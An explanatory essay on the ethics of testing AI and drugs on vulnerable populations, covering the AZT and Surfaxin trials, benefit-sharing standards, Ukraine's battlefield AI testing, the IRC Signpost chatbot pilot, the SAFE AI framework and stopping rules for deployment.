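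### Two disputed drug trials

Compensation deals with harm after it happens, but research ethicists have argued for longer about what sponsors owe a poor community simply for hosting a study. Two cases from the 1990s and 2001 shaped that dispute.

A series of trials compared a short course of the HIV drug AZT with a placebo. The long course had cut the share of babies infected by their mothers from about 26% to 8% in 1994, but it cost about $800 per mother and included a drip during labour, so most African health services could not provide it. Critics said researchers should have compared the short course with the long one, so that every woman received the drug.

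Comparing the short course with the long one would have protected the women in the trials but might not have shown whether the short course was better than no treatment. Suppose 15% of babies became infected after the short course and 8% after the long one. A ministry that could never afford the long course would still not know whether the short one helped, because the untreated infection rate in its own clinics might have been 15% or 30%. A placebo trial in Thailand settled the question in 1998. About 9% of babies became infected after the short course, compared with 19% after the placebo, and Thailand went on to offer treatment nationally.

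The second case concerned premature babies whose lungs lack surfactant, the substance that keeps the air sacs open. Public Citizen's *Request to the Department of Health and Human Services to halt plans* (2001), a letter from an American consumer group, describes a trial that the drug company Discovery Laboratories was planning in Bolivia, Ecuador, Peru and Mexico. The company wanted to test a synthetic surfactant, Surfaxin, in hospitals that had no surfactant, and to give 325 sick babies a placebo. US regulators had already approved four surfactants, and they acknowledged in their documents that people would consider such a trial unethical in the United States. In Europe, the company planned to give every baby either Surfaxin or an approved drug.

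Public Citizen estimated that the placebo would cost 17 lives. It assumed that 30% of the babies would die without surfactant, that lung disease would cause half of those deaths, and that surfactant would prevent 34% of them:

325 × 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.34 ≈ 17

The estimate is rough, since the figure of one half came from American hospitals before surfactants existed.

Defenders of the trial pointed out that the company would modernise the hospitals' intensive care units. Alex London's *Justice and the Human Development Approach to International Research* (2005) quotes Robert Temple of the US Food and Drug Administration, who thought that "all the people in the trial would have been better off".

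### What sponsors owe the host community

Four standards compete in this debate, and the two cases show where they differ.

The least controversial standard is **responsiveness**, which requires research to address the health needs of the people who host it. The HIV trials met it easily, because Africa had the most infected mothers and needed a cheaper treatment. Surfaxin is a more doubtful case. Babies in the four countries were dying of the disease, but drugs for it already existed, and the obstacle was their price, $1,079 to $2,440 per course. Lecture slides from the NIH, the US medical research agency, describe Surfaxin as a "me-too" product. A fifth surfactant would help these babies only if it were much cheaper.

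**Reasonable availability** is the further principle that a sponsor should make sure the host community can get a product that works. At first Discovery Laboratories offered Surfaxin at reduced cost to the hospitals in the trial. After the protest, its president promised a very low price throughout the host countries for ten years, according to an update in Public Citizen's *Letter Requesting that HHS Halt Plans for Unethical Placebo-Controlled Study*. Such a promise can be worth little. Surfaxin did not win US approval until 2012, and the company stopped making it in 2015.

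A group of ethicists who met in 2001 thought this standard too rigid, because much research produces no product and a community might prefer a different benefit. They proposed **fair benefits**, under which the community negotiates a package and decides whether it is enough. Bioethics Today's *For a Few Benefits More* mocks the idea with an imaginary sponsor that refuses to supply the drug but offers five boreholes for clean water. This is a little unfair, because a village without clean water might sensibly choose the boreholes. The serious worry is that a desperate village will accept too little, such as a single borehole.

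London argues that this approach uses the wrong baseline, because it measures whether people end up better off than they were without considering why they were so badly off. He takes an example from the economist Amartya Sen. In the early 1980s, food production fell by 11 or 12% in Sudan and Ethiopia, and both had massive famines. Botswana and Zimbabwe avoided famine despite falls of 17% and 38%, because their governments supported people's incomes and brought in extra food. If poor health also results partly from the choices of governments and companies, some of those governments and companies may owe people more than the status quo.

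On his **human development** view, a community's institutions should give everyone a fair chance to develop and use their basic capacities, and foreign research should help those institutions serve people better. The HIV trials could satisfy this view if clinics could realistically deliver the short course. The better intensive care units in the Surfaxin trial would count in its favour, but its research question mattered mainly to a company seeking sales in rich countries.

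London's view explains what is wrong with treating poverty as a convenient research condition. It is less helpful to a committee that must decide quickly on a particular study, because applying it requires judging what whole institutions need and who should provide it. *The Fair Benefits Approach Revisited* agrees that the fair benefits approach has a fundamental flaw, but questions whether research must always address diseases common in the host country, since other research might sometimes do more for people's health.

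### How a deal can help both sides and exploit one

Temple was probably right to defend the Surfaxin placebo trial as better than no trial, but it was much worse than a trial the company could have run instead, in which every baby received an active drug. If there were two groups of 325 babies and Surfaxin worked as well as older drugs, Public Citizen's figures imply that surfactant would save 17 babies in the placebo trial, 33 in the alternative trial, and none without a trial.

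Public Citizen's *Placebo-Controlled Drug Trial in Latin America Redesigned* (2001) announced in April that the company had changed its plan and that no baby would receive a placebo. A comparison of Surfaxin with two older surfactants, published in 2005, enrolled babies in Latin America and Eastern Europe, although London writes that the trial moved to the United States after the change. Such a move would have meant that Latin American hospitals lost their new equipment because of the critics, but the protest seems to have led to a better trial rather than none.

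Suppose a company saves $100,000 by testing a chatbot in a camp instead of a European city, and the test exposes residents to risks they would accept for $10,000. Any payment between those sums leaves both sides better off. Sharing the $90,000 gain equally would mean paying residents $55,000. But if three other camps also want the pilot, the company can offer $11,000. Residents would still consent, but they would gain only $1,000 while the company gained $89,000.

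A fair split could be unequal, since the company may have taken financial risks. But the only reason for a split of 89 to 1 is that the residents have nowhere else to go. This is what Wertheimer meant by a deal that benefits both sides but is still exploitative.

Defenders can ask how giving residents $1,000 can be worse than staying away, which the company has every right to do. A single camp that insists on $55,000 may indeed lose its pilot, so camps should bargain together. If every agency demands the same minimum, the company can't play one camp off against another, and it still gains $45,000 by agreeing. McElhinney and colleagues similarly expect joint pressure on large technology suppliers to work better than one agency's attempt to change its terms.

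The aid agency is also less free to stay away than the company is. It is in the camp because it has taken on a duty to the residents, so it can't defend a bad deal for them by saying that it could have done nothing.

### Fair terms for an AI pilot

The same standards give different answers about what should happen when an AI pilot ends.

| Term | Reasonable availability | Fair benefits | Human development |
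|---|---|---|---|
| Continued access | Required if the tool works | Residents may trade it for something else | Required where local services have come to depend on it |
| Price | Low enough for local services to pay | Open to negotiation | Must not take money from more useful services |
| Local languages | Required if people can't use the tool without them | Can count as payment | Most valuable if local groups can reuse the work |
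| Control of data | Little guidance | Residents may share data in return for benefits | Local institutions should have a say over later uses |
| Trained staff | Little guidance | Can count as payment | Central, because skills remain when the supplier leaves |
| Published results | Required by newer guidelines, which cover knowledge too | Open to negotiation | Required, so that local services can act on them |

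Under all but one of the standards, the first question would also be whether the pilot meets a local need. A chatbot that helps Somali speakers find a clinic does. Testing software on them to sell it to European insurers is closer to the proposed Surfaxin trial. The exception is the fair benefits standard, under which a negotiator would simply ask for more in return.

A promise of continued access guarantees less for AI than for a drug, because a supplier can technically keep it while replacing the model that was tested. Agencies therefore need a say over updates and a way to leave the supplier. McElhinney and colleagues recommend contracts that let agencies delay an update to a high-risk system until they have assessed it, and take their data when they leave.

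A free pilot can become expensive later if, for example, a supplier charges nothing for a year and then asks for $60,000. An agency that pays its local advisers $6,000 each must then decide whether the chatbot is worth as much as ten advisers, and it may already have let its advisers go.

Residents could gain most from language work, because few companies do it unprompted. At a panel reported on by CDAC Network, Stella Suge of FilmAid Kenya said that her organisation translates information into 19 languages for people in refugee camps, and that commercial tools support those languages poorly. Residents who correct a chatbot's Somali are doing skilled work that improves a commercial product. The company could pay them, or give the corrected text to local organisations with the residents' permission.

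Data raises a similar issue. Access Now's *Private tech, humanitarian problems* describes a "data-for-aid dynamic" in which the relationship between aid groups and the people they help has become increasingly transactional. Madigan, in *Responsible AI in Humanitarian Delivery*, rules out training community-facing systems on people's raw conversations and wants communities to be able to veto projects. A veto would strengthen their position more than consultation would, because a company has to improve its offer to people who can refuse it. *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence* argues that workshops and local data collection are not enough if outsiders still choose the model and decide what risks to accept.

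Outsiders can rarely check the terms agencies accept. The International Rescue Committee says that Google.org, Anthropic and others have supplied computing, tools and technical help, and that it publishes its failures as well as its guidance, but it doesn't say what the companies receive in return. The World Food Programme disclosed more in 2019, when it announced a five-year, $45 million partnership with the data company Palantir. It said Palantir could not use the programme's data for commercial gain, but neither refugees nor other agencies could read the contract to confirm this.

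The agency that negotiates the terms also has its own interests. Its headquarters benefits immediately from free licences and a famous partner, while residents bear the consequences of the system's errors. Publishing the main terms before the pilot would let residents see what the agency had accepted on their behalf, and would help people in the next camp know what to ask for.

### Testing weapons in Ukraine

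In an aid project, the people exposed to an AI system are at least supposed to benefit from it. An army uses a weapon to protect some people by harming others, and mistakes may kill civilians nearby.

Ukraine openly invites companies to test weapons in its war against Russia's invasion. In July 2025 its state-backed technology group Brave1 launched a programme called Test in Ukraine for products including drones, electronic warfare equipment and AI-driven systems. Ukrinform's *Ukraine invites foreign arms manufacturers to test their weapons* explains that companies send a product, train Ukrainian soldiers online, and then receive a report on how it performed. Companies can also run the tests themselves.

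Brave1 says the tests show Ukraine what technology is available. According to Digital State UA's *Ukraine Becomes Real-Time Lab for Global Military Innovation*, Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital minister, presented the programme as a way for foreign partners to "innovate faster and more effectively". Ukraine also hopes to make some of the products. The Defense Post's *Ukraine Invites Foreign Defense Tech Firms to Test Weapons on Battlefield* reports that the programme offers foreign companies partnerships with Ukrainian manufacturers.

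The first test was less dangerous than the slogans suggest. The German company Diehl tested a ground robot at a brigade's training ground, where experienced soldiers could comment on it and no enemy or civilian was in its path. A research ethicist would recommend starting there.

Ukraine also shares its camera recordings. *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the country opened a "Dataroom" with Palantir, where Ukrainian companies can train and check their algorithms. More than 100 companies had access by June, but EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software* notes that public releases don't give the data rights or commercial terms.

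In August, Britain became the first foreign country to gain access to a second platform, Avengers AI Labs, which holds about 5 million images and video frames. *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that up to 12 British companies may train models on the data but may not take it out of Ukraine's protected system. In return, according to *Ukraine Opens Its 'Avengers' AI Battlefield Database To UK* (Shrivastav), the two countries will develop sensors and low-power chips together, and Britain will share designs for parts of its Scalp missiles.

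Ukraine has a much better deal, by the fair benefits standard, than most camps could get. It has something its partners want and can't obtain elsewhere, it keeps control of the data, and it receives technology it needs. The tests also respond to an urgent local need, since Ukrainians are under attack.

The strongest objections concern people who had no part in the exchange. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, reports that the first product will go to a British defence site, partly to protect bases "from protestors". Airports, prisons and railways may follow. Software trained on images of soldiers and tanks would then be used to monitor British civilians, much as Molnar fears border technology will spread to everyone else. Perimeter sensors are much less dangerous than armed drones, but the protesters had no say in the exchange and have gained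 nothing from it.

There is little published criticism of Test in Ukraine itself. The OECD's *Ukraine Launches Platform for Foreign AI-Enabled Weapons Testing in Active War Zone* (2025) warns of "significant risks" but mentions no actual harm. It is an entry from an automated monitor and does not represent the OECD's official view. The International Committee of the Red Cross has objected more specifically to some of the weapons that such a programme might attract. Since 2021 it has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target human beings and on those whose effects people can't adequately predict, and the effects of a new prototype are almost by definition hard to predict.

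The available performance figures don't address that concern. Ukraine's defence ministry says that systems trained on the Avengers data help to identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time. If drones filmed 1,000 military vehicles and 9,000 civilian ones, software with that detection rate would find 700 of the military vehicles. If it also mistook 5% of the civilian vehicles for targets, it would mark 450 of them, and nearly two in five of its alerts would be wrong. The 70% figure would be the same if the software made no such mistakes, because it measures only the share of targets found and not the risk to civilian drivers.

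Some ideas from research ethics don't apply on a battlefield. No army asks enemy soldiers for consent, and a weapon that harms them may be working as intended. The laws of war govern whom soldiers may attack. Consent still makes sense for the Ukrainian soldiers who try out a prototype. Because they are used to following orders, they may find it hard to refuse, so commanders should ask for volunteers where they can.

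Other protections carry over better. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful before they use it. That resembles an ethics review, except that each state reviews its own weapons. Testers can also start at a training ground, keep a person in control, and agree beforehand on what would make them stop.

Good records matter as much in battlefield testing as they do in a clinic. Brave1's reports go to the manufacturers, who mainly want to know whether the product hit its target. If the software mistook a bus for a troop carrier, the next army to buy it would also need to know about the error, and the passengers' families would need a record of it to make a claim.

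## Safeguards aid organisations have tried

Brave1 reports a weapon's failures to its manufacturer. The International Rescue Committee (IRC) has made some of its chatbot's failures public, and its Signpost pilot is a good example of testing a tool in stages. SAFE AI, the British-funded framework, and two workshops with earthquake survivors in Türkiye deal mainly with who should have a say over a tool.

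### The Signpost pilot

Signpost's moderators, many of whom are displaced, answer questions about asylum, shelter and work through channels such as WhatsApp. Signpost estimated that it reached about 3% of the world's displaced people. The Star's *AI could help scale humanitarian responses* (2024) reports that the IRC wanted to reach half of all displaced people within three years.

According to Signpost's roadmap, developers built a prototype between February and April 2024, and staff assessed its answers before anyone built the pilot version. From August, the chatbot drafted replies using Signpost's own articles, and moderators decided what to send. The Star reported that the chatbot worked in 11 languages and ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

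The test lasted six months and covered Greece, Italy, El Salvador and Kenya. Moderators and protection officers, who help people at risk of violence or abuse, judged whether each answer was safe, centred on the client and sensitive to trauma. Annan reports that the share of answers that passed rose from 52% to 77%, and that staff said they worked about 70% faster.

But nearly one in four answers still failed, so the IRC had a human check every response before it was sent. The most sensitive questions never went to the model. This largely answers the critics' objection, because the tool's main risk to clients was that a moderator would approve a bad draft.

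### What a pass meant

The 77% reflects Signpost's quality criteria rather than accuracy. Signpost's *AI Quality Framework* defines a trauma-informed answer as one with supportive language that matches the client's tone. A client-centred answer is clear, simple and specific to the person's problem. A safe answer contains no personal opinions, stereotypes or political statements, protects confidentiality, and refers the client to an expert when necessary. Signpost considered making accuracy a separate criterion but decided its chosen measures partly covered it.

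As written, the three criteria would pass a chatbot answer that kindly and clearly told a woman in Athens she had 30 days to appeal when she had ten. A moderator who knew the law would surely have failed that answer, but the definitions don't require moderators who don't know the law to check it. An answer with the right deadline could also fail for sounding cold, so the 23% of answers that failed is not the share that were dangerous.

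The percentages also come without the number of answers scored. If staff scored 100 answers, the true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 85%. With 1,000 answers, the range would be 74% to 80%. A rising pass rate is easier to interpret if staff put the same questions to every version, because otherwise the questions may have become easier.

### Errors the reviewers missed

Human review protects clients only as well as the reviewers notice mistakes, and the pass rate says nothing about that. An agency can estimate it by having a second person check a random sample of drafts without seeing the first reviewer's verdicts. If the first reviewer finds *a* faulty drafts, the second finds *b*, and *m* of these are the same drafts, the total number of faulty drafts is roughly:

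a × b ÷ m

Suppose the moderator flags 40 drafts out of 200, the second reviewer flags 36, and 30 drafts are on both lists. The estimated number of faulty drafts is 40 × 36 ÷ 30 = 48, so the moderator let about eight through. The formula assumes that the two reviewers miss errors independently. If neither has heard that a law changed last week, both will miss the same errors and the estimate will be too low.

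The scores also measure the answers, not what happened to the people who received them. They don't show how often moderators made mistakes before they had the chatbot, so they can't show whether clients were safer with it.

### When clients use the chatbot directly

Signpost's roadmap for 2025 included a procedure for deciding whether to let the AI answer clients directly, with a final report due in April. Staff were to study the pilot's failures and decide which questions the AI should answer and which it should pass to a moderator. Signpost also planned an automatic evaluator that would cut the time people spent scoring answers by 80%, but an evaluator built on the staff's criteria would have the same weakness on accuracy.

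The International Rescue Committee (IRC) says that it designed the later system to respond directly only when proven reliable, and that it is evaluating the agents for efficiency, quality and unintended effects. It doesn't give the results or say what level of reliability was enough. The IRC also submitted a profile, *International Rescue Committee (IRC)*, to data.org, which helped to fund the work. The profile reports 9,202 people served, 11 countries reached and 99% uptime, but these figures don't measure whether the chatbot's answers were correct.

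An aid agency could add user tests like those the British government ran on its own chatbot. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) describes 99 remote sessions in which people each tried to complete five timed tasks. Another 15 people kept diaries for a week, and staff scored 1,084 pairs of questions and answers. Later, 641 people tried the chatbot in an app and asked 2,670 questions in four weeks. Timed tasks can reveal that someone has misunderstood a correct answer, which scoring the answer can't. An agency could set camp residents similar tasks, such as finding out where to lodge an appeal, before anyone relied on the chatbot for a real task.

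Funding cuts make this kind of patience harder. Andre Heller, who took charge of Signpost in 2020, told staff at its software supplier that aid cuts in 2025 had forced his team to give up its independence and merge with another. He said the work in 2026 "isn't about experiments with AI anymore" but about scale. He wants that scale to bring measurable impact. Measuring it would require following up with clients, which the pilot's scores did not cover.

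### How SAFE AI works

McElhinney and colleagues published SAFE AI in May 2026 and revised it in August. It is voluntary, and an agency that adopts it first places its planned use of AI in one of three risk tiers.

| Tier | Typical use | Usual time needed | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Internal advice that staff can easily reverse | 1 to 2 days | A short assessment and record |
| 2 | Shapes priorities or targeting, with human oversight | 1 to 2 weeks | Full assessment, technical checks, some community involvement |
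| 3 | Directly affects access to aid, protection or information | Varies, with continuing work | All of the above, full co-design with the community, and probably outside specialists |

If the team is unsure, it should choose the higher tier. It should reconsider the choice whenever the model changes or the setting becomes more dangerous.

The project then goes through four stages: defining the problem, design, development, and deployment with monitoring. Each stage has a decision gate, where the agency checks whether the project meets the conditions for continuing. The people who build the system are not allowed to approve its launch. Throughout the project, the team keeps a transparency card updated with the system's purpose, data, risks, test results, complaints procedure and past decisions. The agency publishes the card before launch.

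The framework also lists problems that should lead an agency to pause, redesign or stop a project if it can't fix them. They include the lack of any way for people to challenge a mistake, nobody being clearly accountable, and a disproportionate effect on people who can't opt out. Another is adopting AI mainly because of urgency, cost or donors' expectations, without clear evidence that it will improve people's lives. Aid cuts are driving much of the current interest in AI, so agencies that applied this last condition would have to turn down some popular projects.

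### Taking a ranking model through the gates

In the invented camp described earlier, residents' committees choose 4,000 of 10,000 households for cash payments, and a company offers a model to make the choice instead.

In the first stage, the team has to state the problem without mentioning AI, for example "the committees miss some of the neediest families" rather than "our cash programme has no AI". The model belongs in Tier 3 because families' payments would depend on it. At the gate, the agency asks what evidence supports the expected improvement and where it comes from. If the only evidence is the company's results from another country, the agency might let design work begin on condition that the model is not yet used to make any decisions.

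In the second stage, residents help design the system. They might ask for a committee member to review every refusal and for families to be able to appeal in person. The team also prohibits some practices outright, such as ranking a household whose records are missing.

In the third stage, the agency signs a contract that gives it advance notice of updates, the right to delay them and the right to have outsiders audit the system. It then tests the model in shadow mode and visits households to check the results. The model would have missed 600 of the 4,000 neediest households, while the committees missed 400, so the agency should stop at this point.

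Under SAFE AI, teams test a model against performance indicators, but the test might not show that the model does worse than the committees, because the result depends on which indicators the team chooses. If the target is to reach at least 80% of the neediest households, a model that reaches 85% passes, even though the committees reached 90%. The team therefore needs to make the committees' performance the standard before anyone sees the results.

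If the model had done better, the fourth stage would begin with publishing the card and telling residents, including families who never use the software. CDAC Network's *SAFE AI Framework* expressly recognises these families' right to know. The agency would also need a written plan, agreed before launch, setting out what would make it switch the model off and how it would find and help anyone the model had harmed.

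### What residents of Antakya decided

The Turkish city of Antakya reportedly lost more than 80% of its buildings in the earthquakes of early 2023. According to its *How to manage AI risks*, the British foundation Nesta went there in November 2024 to ask 24 residents about Automated Damage Assessment, a Red Cross tool that finds damaged buildings in satellite images.

A local facilitator ran two workshops. Residents watched short animations about how people assess damage now, how the tool works, where it goes wrong and what might make it safer. They asked experts questions, discussed the answers and voted. They weighed faster and safer assessment against the risk that the tool would underestimate damage and send aid to the wrong places.

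Of the participants, 92% were positive about using the tool in future disasters in their area. The safeguards they most wanted were staff training and continued monitoring of the tool's effects. They also compared the tool with the human assessors it would assist, rather than with a perfect system. One resident pointed out that a disaster on that scale affects assessors deeply, which could make their work less accurate.

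Asking people in advance avoids some of the problems with consent in an emergency. The residents knew what an earthquake was like, but they didn't have to agree in order to get a tent. The workshops are also evidence against the common assumption that communities will refuse AI.

Still, 24 people chosen for their diversity can't speak for a city. They could say which risks they would accept, but they depended on the Red Cross, which had evaluated its own tool, to know how large those risks were. If the software missed a third of the collapsed houses in outlying villages, residents at a workshop in the city wouldn't find out. They could also only give advice and had no power to block the tool.

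Nesta used the results to draft an AI Safety Label, which combines the residents' views, the Red Cross evaluation and a recommendation on whether to use the tool. Aid workers told Nesta they badly needed practical guidance, but couldn't see their organisations adopting the label unless donors strongly endorsed it or large agencies tried it first.

### Protections borrowed from clinical trials

Medical researchers register a trial before it starts, so that they can't switch afterwards to a measure that makes the results look better. An independent board watches the results and follows rules agreed in advance on when to recommend stopping. The researchers are expected to publish whatever they find. Signpost and SAFE AI have parts of each of these protections. The costs below are rough guesses for a six-month chatbot pilot, assuming outside experts charge $400 a day.

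| Protection | Signpost pilot | SAFE AI | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | A roadmap, but no pass mark in it | A card published before launch, though not before testing | A day or two of staff time |
| Independent monitoring | The IRC's own staff scored the answers | Separate sign-off inside the agency, with outside audit planned | About $14,400 for three experts, two days a month each |
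| Stopping rules | Sensitive questions withheld, with no numerical limit given | The agency must define what triggers a pause | A few hours to write, plus follow-up calls |
| Publishing failures | The failure rate, but not effects on clients | Test results and decisions go on the card | About a week of writing, and some embarrassment |

The IRC made the cautious choice when it decided that 77% was too low. But the missing pass mark matters because, if an agency sets no standard beforehand, a team under pressure can look at a result of 85% and decide that it is enough.

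A stopping rule for direct use could be simple. Suppose an agency can tolerate a chatbot that seriously misleads one client in 200. It phones 200 randomly chosen clients during the first weeks and agrees to pause the service if it finds four who were seriously misled. The rule has about a 2% chance of pausing the service unnecessarily if the true rate is one in 200, and about an 85% chance of pausing it if the true rate is six in 200, often well before the last call. The agency should stop the chatbot immediately if a death is linked to one of its answers, whatever the count.

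Somebody also has to decide whether a case is serious. Staff whose jobs depend on the chatbot may be tempted to classify the fourth case as minor, and this is the best reason to pay outsiders to decide. In the Ebola vaccine trial in Guinea, an independent board advised the researchers to stop delaying vaccination.

The calls would be the largest extra task for the agency's own staff. At half an hour each, 200 calls would take 100 hours, but they would also provide the information about clients that the Signpost pilot lacked. McElhinney and colleagues point out other costs that agencies tend to forget, including translation, payment for residents' time and repeated technical checks while a system is in use.

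### The argument over independent assurance

Independent assurance means that a body with no stake in a system checks it against a common standard. In their paper on the governance gap, McElhinney and colleagues point out that aircraft manufacturers don't certify their own planes and that drug safety depends on independent review. They argue that even the best-run aid agency can't independently verify its own claims. SAFE AI doesn't yet provide this check. Agencies apply the framework themselves, and the independent audit service is a planned second phase that still needs investment.

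The most obvious objection is delay. A Tier 2 review takes one or two weeks, which is too long for a damage map after an earthquake, but an agency can do most of the review beforehand, as it can with an ethics review. This is harder when a new emergency leads to a use the agency didn't foresee. It might then reasonably start with a version that only advises staff while the review continues.

The worry about large agencies is harder to answer. A $20,000 audit would take 1% of a $2 million programme's budget but 20% of a $100,000 one's. SAFE AI's tiers depend on the risk to people, not the size of the organisation, so a local group with a legal-advice chatbot has the same duties as a UN agency. That is fair to the refugees, who need correct advice whoever provides it, but it could push local groups out. McElhinney and colleagues reply that without a shared service, only rich agencies will be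 able to use AI safely. A shared service would answer the worry if donors paid for it. An auditor could then test a widely used chatbot once and publish the results, and each local group would need to check only its own language and list of services.

Assurance could also protect agencies more than the people they serve. McElhinney and colleagues say that after a failure, people would ask agencies "Did you follow the standard?" instead of "Why did you do this?" That would reassure an agency director, but a family that lost its food because of a faulty model would still want to know why. A good standard would therefore have to require compensation as well as paperwork.

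### Whether safeguards have stopped anything

The Signpost pilot is the clearest case of a safeguard changing a deployment, although the evidence comes from the IRC itself. Because the chatbot scored poorly, the IRC kept a human in charge of every answer and built a different system. Protection officers among the reviewers also noticed that the chatbot was giving people orders, so Signpost added a fourth criterion to the test, which requires answers to be honest about the service's limits and to avoid commands.

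The organisation in Coppi's research also stopped a deployment when it closed its helpline chatbot, but only after a routine update had reached the service. A contractual right to refuse updates might have prevented this.

The Antakya workshops produced a recommendation, but Nesta doesn't report that the Red Cross changed the tool or its plans as a result. CDAC Network explains the purpose of SAFE AI's gates but doesn't name a tool that a gate has stopped. The framework is only seven months old, so the lack of an example proves little.

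SAFE AI's design may also hide the cases where it stops an unsuitable tool. Agencies publish the transparency card in the fourth stage, so there may be no public record of a tool that failed at an earlier stage, and another agency could buy it without knowing that it had failed. SAFE AI already asks teams to record why they rejected a tool and what would have to change before they reconsidered it. Publishing that record would take little extra work.
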